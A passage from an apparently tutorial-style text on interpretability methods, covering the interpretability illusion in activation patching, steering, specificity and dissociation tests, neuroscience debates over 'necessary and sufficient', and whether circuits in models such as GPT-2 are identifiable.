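output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is *disconnected* because its output weight is zero. The second is *dormant*, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input.

Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

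1. The activation (5, 0, 5) extends 5/√2 along this direction, and (1, 0, 1) extends 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying the difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the researcher had patched the third neuron. But the third neuron hasn't changed, and patching either of the first two neurons alone has no effect. The patch transferred the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron to the dormant neuron, which can change the output.

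Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to choose a name. An MLP between these two groups of heads seems to play little part. They looked for the signal in this MLP and in the residual stream using distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, and measured what percentage of the logit difference disappeared. A result above 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

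| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

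Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the entire MLP removes none. Most of the direction's effect vanishes when its disconnected part is removed, as would happen with the dormant pathway in the toy network. Such directions are easy to find in an MLP because it converts 3,072 neuron activations into only 768 numbers, which leaves at least three-quarters of the dimensions disconnected. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and further experiments supported it.

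Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test would also reject good directions. In the toy network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching 5 into 1 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so the neuron that carries the signal appears to keep only a fifth of its effect. However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, and this calculation doesn't. With rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes. The illusory direction would pass as well, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore explains the illusion but is too small to show whether the test works.

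Wu and colleagues also object that a direction that changes 4.2% of answers doesn't count as a finding, since they often see figures around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect this size would reliably change the answer. The two groups agree that the MLP contributes almost nothing to detecting the order of the names, but disagree about whether to call the direction an illusion or an interesting fact about the network's geometry. That label matters less to a claim about how the model ordinarily does the task than the result of replacing the whole MLP's activations. If replacing them all with real ones from the other sentence has no effect, the MLP isn't what makes the model treat the two sentences differently.

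*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this comparison more generally, and notes that patching the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). A modest excess is therefore not enough to reject a direction. The excess is smaller in the agreement circuit, where Yao and colleagues found a single direction in their attention head with a sufficiency of 71%, against 68% for the whole head.

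Patched activations often fall outside the model's normal range. Suppose natural activations always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9). The result, (0.9, 0.9), is about 1.27 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this kind of patching will produce such points if researchers patch enough pairs, and finds that three popular methods produce unnatural activations. Many of these activations may be harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests which detection methods pick out the harmful ones. It gives models extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts, so that the correct verdict is known in advance.

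### What steering shows

The toy network also shows why steering is weak evidence about how a model normally works. The second neuron is 0 on every real input, so it normally contributes nothing to the output. But setting it to 2 raises the output by 4, so a researcher who steered it would conclude that it controls the output, when the experiment shows only that the neuron *can* change it.

Restoring partly avoids this mistake because the inserted value comes from a real run. Researchers who steer can get similar protection by measuring unmodified runs. For a direction that makes a model refuse requests, they would measure how far the activations extend along it when the model refuses and when it complies. If the values are the same, the direction can't be what distinguishes the two cases. If they differ, the researchers can steer by no more than that difference and see whether the model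 still refuses. They should then remove the direction on requests the model normally refuses, because only a loss of refusals there would show that the model had been relying on it.

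## Telling the mechanism from a general precondition

Suppose a researcher takes the entire residual stream after the third layer of GPT-2 small, at every position, as the "component". Overwriting it with its values from the corrupted prompt destroys the preference for "Mary", so the stream is necessary. Copying its clean values into the corrupted run restores the preference completely, so it is also sufficient by the restoring test. But the stream passes both tests for every other task the model can do, because the later layers receive no other input. Passing them therefore doesn't show how the model chooses a name.

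Smaller components can be general preconditions too. The first MLP layer is probably one, since ablating it damages so much that Yao and colleagues left it out of their comparison. To claim that a component explains a particular behaviour, a researcher also has to show *specificity*, meaning that removing the component harms that behaviour much more than unrelated ones.

### Single and double dissociation

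Neuropsychologists have long faced this problem when they infer what a part of the brain does from the abilities patients lose after damage to it. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could still repeat a short string of digits but could hardly form new lasting memories of events. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, where damage impairs one ability but spares another, a *single dissociation*. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different systems, but forming lasting memories might just be more demanding, so that any serious damage would impair it first.

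In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with the opposite problem, K.F., who could repeat back only a digit or two but formed lasting memories normally. The two patients together make a *double dissociation*. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because if lasting memory were just the more fragile ability, K.F. should have lost it too.

In models, researchers use ablations instead of patients. The table shows three hypothetical results for two circuits, one found on the Mary-and-John task and the other on addition. Each figure is the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

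| Result | Ablate name circuit: names | Ablate name circuit: addition | Ablate addition circuit: names | Ablate addition circuit: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Single dissociation | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| No dissociation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the researchers had ablated only the name circuit, they could not have told the first two results apart. In the second result, the name task may simply be easy to disrupt.

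Biologists often report single dissociations. In a Caltech thesis on fruit flies, Cao describes a small cluster of neurons that is necessary and sufficient for a wing threat display but not necessary for lunging or tussling. A double dissociation would also require neurons that are necessary for lunging but not for the wing threat.

Even a double dissociation does not prove two separate modules exist. In 1995 David Plaut damaged different parts of a small neural network that had learned to read words. Some damage impaired its reading of abstract words more, and other damage impaired its reading of concrete words more, although no part of the network was devoted to either kind.

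### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits in language models are specific. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)";
- the Mary-and-John task;
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage;
- easy multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark;
- harder science questions from the same benchmark.

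The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each model and task, Li and Subramani:

1. estimated, on each of 1,000 examples, how much patching each component would change the log-probability of the right answer, and listed the top 10%;
2. took as the task's circuit every component that appeared in at least half of these lists;
3. zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples;
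4. did the same with a random set of other components, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks.

They estimated the effects in step 1 because patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long. They multiplied the difference in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with the activation. One method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. The other, RelP, calculates the gradient under modified rules meant to approximate real patching better.

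They then calculated three quantities:

reuse = average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = fall from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Suppose a model normally scores 90%, but scores 75% when the random set is ablated and 30% when the circuit is ablated. Necessity is then (75 − 30) / 90, or 0.5. If ablating the other tasks' circuits leaves the score at 33% on average, the specificity gap is the 60-point drop from ablating the circuit minus the 57-point average drop from ablating the others, or 3 points. Ablating the circuit therefore lowers the score much more than ablating a random set of the same size, but only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit.

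This is roughly what Li and Subramani found for circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks. Circuits of single neurons showed the opposite pattern.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
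| Gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The circuits of whole components found with EAP-IG were much the same from one example to the next. Removing a task's own circuit did serious damage, but removing another task's circuit did about as much.

The circuits may differ so little partly because the units are coarse. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the average list for addition contained 23.7 of them. The model could do hardly any task with so many removed. But the circuits in the two Llama models and Qwen include more attention heads, and their gaps were also close to zero (−0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points).

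Li and Subramani also looked for a task-specific part inside each circuit. For every pair of tasks, they ablated the components shared by both circuits and those unique to one, using only components that appeared in every example's list. Ablating the shared components usually did the most damage. Ablating the components unique to a circuit mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, because ablating its unique components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

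In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whichever words matter for the task. From the last position, it directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the Mary-and-John task. A researcher who had studied only the Mary-and-John task might well have labelled it a name head.

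### Too coarse or too fine

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. Sparse autoencoder features, which they tried only in Gemma 2 2B, did not solve this problem. The feature circuits had a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits and were about as specific, but they were only slightly more consistent.

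The specificity gap is hard to interpret for neuron circuits because they differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour questions has about 6,900 neurons and the one for the harder science questions about 170. The necessity test corrects for size, but the specificity gap doesn't, so the colour circuit might harm its own task more than other circuits do just because it is larger. The science questions are better evidence of specificity. Ablating their 170 neurons removed at least 55% of the model's accuracy on them, while ablating other tasks' circuits, which average about 2,600 neurons, removed no more than 31% on average.

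The Mary-and-John task did not fit the pattern, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next. If so, a circuit made only of recurring components will leave out those that select the name, which may explain why ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

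The choice of method also affects which components end up in the circuit. For the same task, the average overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits (the number of components in both, divided by the number in either) was only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the tasks needed only short answers, so larger models or longer tasks may give different results.

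Li and Subramani also suggest that sharing components across tasks may be a strength of the models rather than a failure of the method. A model that reuses the same components to find relevant words could apply them to tasks it has never seen. A component can therefore be part of how the model does a task without being specific to that task.

### The argument over "necessary and sufficient" neurons

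Neuroscientists have argued about the same problem for years. They can now switch chosen neurons on or off with light. If switching the neurons off stops a behaviour and switching them on produces it, they often call the neurons "necessary and sufficient" for that behaviour. Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects to treating such a result as an explanation.

Suppose a cat chases a mouse whenever a scientist activates a certain circuit. On Gomez-Marin's view, the experiment shows that activating the circuit is enough for the scientist to make the cat chase, given everything else already in place, but not what is enough for the cat to chase. Such findings are relative to the conditions of the experiment, and they are usually averages that may not hold for each animal. The method also places no limits on what counts as a behaviour, so researchers can find a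 circuit for anything they can measure.

In 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara criticised the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which appears in about 3,500 papers a year according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). Biologists often describe the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for the retina. In strict logic, "sufficient" would mean that a retina develops whenever the gene is present, but a retina also needs other genes to develop. The Yoshiharas proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead.

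The Yoshiharas argued that the strict phrase "necessary and sufficient" had done harm. Neuroscientists define a *command neuron* as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. The Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape in fish, does not meet this definition. Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, reports that the Yoshiharas counted only three neurons that do, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

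Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use the phrase to summarise two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it, and not to define anything. Nobody thinks the gene would produce a retina in a test tube of water. This seems right about specialists, but it doesn't help an outsider who reads the phrase literally.

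Anderson and Sternberg concede that "necessary and sufficient" is more ambiguous for populations of neurons. If activating a group of neurons triggers aggression and silencing the same group prevents it, different neurons within the group may be responsible for the two results. Anderson and Sternberg would call such a group necessary and sufficient "as a population". The same ambiguity could arise with a circuit of thousands of model neurons.

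The Yoshiharas pointed out that removing neurons that control the legs might make an animal less aggressive just by making it less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg answer that biologists already distinguish *permissive* from *instructive* factors. A car won't move without petrol, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, so petrol is permissive. Pressing the accelerator harder makes the car go faster, so the accelerator is instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so telling them apart requires increasing each one.

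Researchers can do the same to an attention head by multiplying its output by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the preference for "Mary" collapses at 0 but is the same at the other three values, the head is permissive. If the preference grows with each step, the head is instructive. An instructive component can still be general, just as an accelerator makes a car go faster wherever it is going. A component that strengthens every answer would pass this test on every task, so researchers need to scale the component on several tasks to find out whether it mainly strengthens whatever answer the model is giving or helps determine which answer it gives.

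In a later essay for The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Grace Lindsay argues that such claims are a poor fit for complex systems, especially claims of sufficiency. A brain structure can't be sufficient for a mouse's cries, because the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. A complex behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only *jointly*. Lindsay's more serious worry is that neuroscientists rarely know the state of the downstream circuits. Chemicals in the brain can change how these circuits respond, so a slightly different experiment may lead to the opposite conclusion.

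Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by recording and fixing every downstream activation.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed each of the processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

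Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

That conclusion would be wrong. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to depend on different ones. Jonas and Kording expect that the apparent specialisation would not carry over to other games. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step.

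A component can matter for only one of the tasks tested without being specialised for that task. A neuron that matters for addition but not for Li and Subramani's other five tasks might respond to digits, or even to the word "Compute" in the prompt. To find out, researchers would have to test more tasks that each share one feature with addition, such as reading out a number, subtracting, or adding numbers written as words. If ablating the neuron damages every task with digits, the neuron responds to digits in general rather than to addition in particular.

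Language models are more promising than the microprocessor because researchers can choose tasks that differ in only one step and can replace an activation with a realistic value, whereas Jonas and Kording could only remove a part. Unlike the microprocessor's parts, the model's parts were not designed to be general-purpose, though training may have made them so.

### Part of one way to produce the behaviour

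Most components are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient. The philosopher J. L. Mackie described causes of this kind more accurately in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It wasn't sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

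Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if

P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Here A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways in which a fire could start. The "necessary part" need not be irreplaceable, since something else might have combined with X to start the fire. Strevens (2007) restates Mackie's 1974 version of the theory with "non-redundant" in place of "necessary".

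A small network shows what this does to the usual tests. Let nodes A, B and C all copy the input, and let the output be (A AND B) OR C. On input 1:

- ablating A leaves the output at 1, because C is still on, so A is not necessary;
- ablating everything except A gives 0, because A needs B, so A is not sufficient;
- ablating C leaves the output at 1, but then ablating A as well gives 0.

A is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output, but it is an essential part of one of the two ways the network produces it. A name-copying head in GPT-2 small is similar. It depends on earlier heads (X) to identify which name is repeated, and backup heads (Y) can take over if it fails.

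When we say that the short circuit caused this particular fire, Mackie thinks we usually also mean that the short circuit occurred along with the other conditions it needed, and that no other set of conditions sufficient for a fire was present. For a component, this means checking that the rest of its pathway was active on the prompt and that its backups were not. We don't need a full list of the other conditions or of the alternatives. We know that sweets cause tooth decay without knowing everything else that decay requires, and an ablation can likewise show that a head matters before anyone has traced its whole circuit.

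The flammable material was also an INUS condition of the fire, so the definition alone does not separate causes from preconditions. Mackie separated them using the *causal field*, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know what distinguishes people who catch it from everyone else, and then the virus is part of the answer. If they want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, the virus can't explain the difference, because everyone in the field was exposed to it.

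A general precondition of a behaviour is whatever stays the same throughout the field. For a model, the prompts that researchers compare set the field. A component that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all is therefore background among the Mary-and-John sentences, but it may be a cause in English text as a whole. Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether we count a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, so long as we don't count it as both.

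### Changing the whole and watching the part

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for telling a mechanism's working parts from everything else. He called the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and its working parts *constitutive relevance*, and the test *mutual manipulability*. A part is relevant if changing it can change the behaviour and changing the behaviour can change the part.

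In the bottom-up half of the test, researchers damage or stimulate a part and observe the behaviour. In the top-down half, they get the whole system to perform the behaviour and observe the part, as when people memorise words in a brain scanner. Stopping a person's heart would stop them memorising words, but starting to memorise words makes little difference to how the heart pumps. The heart therefore passes the bottom-up half and fails the top-down half, as a precondition should.

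Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016) that the top-down half is impossible as Craver described it. On the theory of causation Craver relied on, a proper intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. But a person's memorising consists of what parts of their brain do, so nobody can change it without directly changing at least some of those parts. Every such intervention is *fat-handed*, meaning that it changes the whole and the part at once, so it can't show that the whole affects the part. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggested that if every attempt to change the behaviour also changes a certain part, the best explanation may be that the part helps to make up the behaviour.

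Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich accepted much of this in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). In their revision, top-down experiments intervene on the input that starts the mechanism, such as the word list, rather than on the behaviour as a whole, so the whole never has to act on its own parts. A part is relevant if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. Researchers show this with matched experiments in which they change the input and observe the part, then change the part and observe the output.

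This version is easy to apply to a neural network. Researchers test the bottom-up half by ablating or patching the component, and the top-down half by changing the prompt and recording the component's activation. For the Mary-and-John task, they would change the second "John" to "Mary" and check whether the head's activation changes. A component that outputs the same constant on every prompt would fail the top-down half, however much damage removing it did.

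The two halves also have to concern the same change. A head might write to the residual stream both a signal for the topic of the text, which varies with the prompt but has no effect on the name, and a constant that later layers need. Changing the prompt changes the head's activation through the topic signal, and zero-ablating the head destroys the behaviour by removing the constant, so the head seems to pass both halves. Patching the head's corrupted activation into the clean run avoids this mistake because it gives the later layers exactly the change that the prompt produced. The constant stays the same, the preference for "Mary" survives, and the head correctly fails.

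Mutual manipulability does not replace a test of specificity, though. Li and Subramani's estimate multiplies how much a component's activation changes with the prompt by how much the score depends on that activation, so the estimate is zero if either factor is zero. The MLP blocks in their circuits had passed an approximate test of both halves of mutual manipulability, but ablating one task's blocks still harmed other tasks about as much as it harmed that task.

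Such a block may be a working part of the mechanisms for both names and addition, just as a binary adder helps to run both Donkey Kong and Pitfall. A researcher tracing how the model arrives at "Mary" should therefore include it, but a developer who wants to remove one behaviour without affecting others should look for something more specific.

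## When several components pass the same tests

Several circuits can each be necessary, sufficient and specific to the same behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence they can collect allows only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only candidate that fits the results of every test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the most common tasks in interpretability are not identifiable, and proves this for a very simple case, the OR network.

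### Breaking the tie in the OR network

In the OR network, nodes A and B both copy the input X, and either is enough to produce the output. The four candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. The first three all match the network when the nodes outside them are set to 0, so we can't use faithfulness to choose between them.

Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No preference for simplicity can break this tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rate {A} and {B} equally. The smallest-circuit rule also does harm here, because it discards the only candidate that includes both pathways.

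Intervening on single nodes does distinguish the candidates. The researcher sets one node to a fixed value in both the full network and the candidate circuit. If the node lies outside the candidate, it is already ablated, so setting it doesn't change the candidate's output. The table shows how often each candidate's output differs from the network's when X is 1 half the time.

| Intervention | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty circuit |
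|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A set to 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| A set to 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B set to 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B set to 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

For example, when A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 on both inputs, but the circuit {B} ignores A and outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. Only {A, B} is right in every row. Setting A to 1 and then to 0 would have been enough to eliminate the other circuits.

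Adding tests can rule out candidates that fit perfectly, but it can't add new ones. In the OR network, we knew which interventions would separate the candidates because we already knew where the two pathways were. Finding such interventions is an unsolved problem in a large model, where a backup may matter only for some inputs.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and test the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation must specify which simpler logic gates the network combines to get XOR, and which neurons compute each gate.

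In one of two searches, they started from circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. There can be many readings because a gate has only two values, while an activation can have more. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and above as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

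In the other search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test each match, they set a step of the algorithm to its value on another input, patched the matching neurons with their activations from that same input, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. The share of tests in which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Both algorithms scored 100%, and the search found 159 different places in the network where one or the other fitted.

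When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from algorithms. The number fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results whether they have more rival explanations or fewer.

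These counts overstate the problem, since two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as two explanations. The success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they involve different intermediate computations.

### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a search to keep as few connections as possible, with all others set to zero, while the model still chose the right name. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

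The two least similar circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of examples, mostly about grammar, Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11% and were right at least 91% of the time.

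They conclude that both circuits are at work in the intact model, and that neither is just a backup that switches on after damage. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were a complete alternative in the intact model, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task in isolation, but not that the model has two independent mechanisms for it.

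Chen and colleagues also looked for a core shared by all the circuits and found just 11 common connections across 20 searches. Three of these were enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to a late attention head, and from that head to the output.

This tiny circuit may not work the way the model does. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower "John" more than "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from how often each name occurs, whereas in the intact model the head attends selectively.

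Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues infer that no single connection is necessary. But when the search could use none of the three, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It did succeed without them when Chen and colleagues split the task in two, with the right name always first in one half and always second in the other. Each half is easier than the original task, though, because a circuit can solve it by always copying the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated.

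### Disjoint sets of neurons

Yavuz tested how many of the neurons in a chosen group were needed to change an answer. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model answered the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and patched them into the two-step question. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

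Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. On 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer alone.

Two separate groups of neurons could pass the same tests without being two mechanisms, if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.7 logits. Whether two separate groups can each reverse the lead then depends on how confident the model is. If the lead is 3 logits, any five neurons will reverse it, so two separate groups of five will each succeed. If the lead is 5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of eight.

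The data fit this account fairly well. The sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

The choice of ablation also affects how many candidate components there seem to be. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, 12 neurons looked important under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because they hardly vary from one question to another. Typically, their activation was about 2.5 and differed by only 0.12 from its average on other questions. Zero ablation therefore removed a nearly constant value that the model relies on for all these questions.

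With zero ablation, separate subsets each produced at least half of the group's effect on 8 of the 10 questions, so a researcher who used only that method would have found many rival subsets. With resampling, the group has almost no effect for any subset to explain. The subsets are different ways to remove a constant, and there is no evidence that any of them represents a particular capital.

### One computation or several?

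Two circuits that share few connections may still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that such circuits usually do. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They made separate datasets from rarer and more common words, searched for circuits three times on each dataset with fresh examples, and obtained 75 circuits.

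In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same word-frequency range shared 39% of their connections on average, and two from different ranges shared 37%. Makou and colleagues tested whether this gap meant that the model handles rare words differently. They started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own range, but these raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on their own.

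The test can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use a cue to choose between two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. In these six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule.

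The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two auditors who used the same software with different but defensible settings would file the same explanation. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations run on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit.

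The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers matter most, and two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by their layers, 27% of pairs still differed.

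Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of them, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of examples, which gives a kappa of 0. If they always agree, kappa is 1. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and takes this as evidence against the circuits being interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

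| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Mary and John |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of examples | Seven choices of method, prompts and score |
| Overlap between circuits | 37–79% on average, depending on the model | 4% at the median |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | 51–95%, rising with circuit size |
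| Agreement on single examples | 78–93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

The accuracy row explains much of the apparent conflict. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits choose the right name 51% of the time, which is about chance. Circuits that perform at chance will disagree with one another whatever the model's mechanism is. The smallest circuits are in the sample largely because Mahale accepted circuits on *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does. Just over half of them qualified this way, so they never had to perform the task alone.

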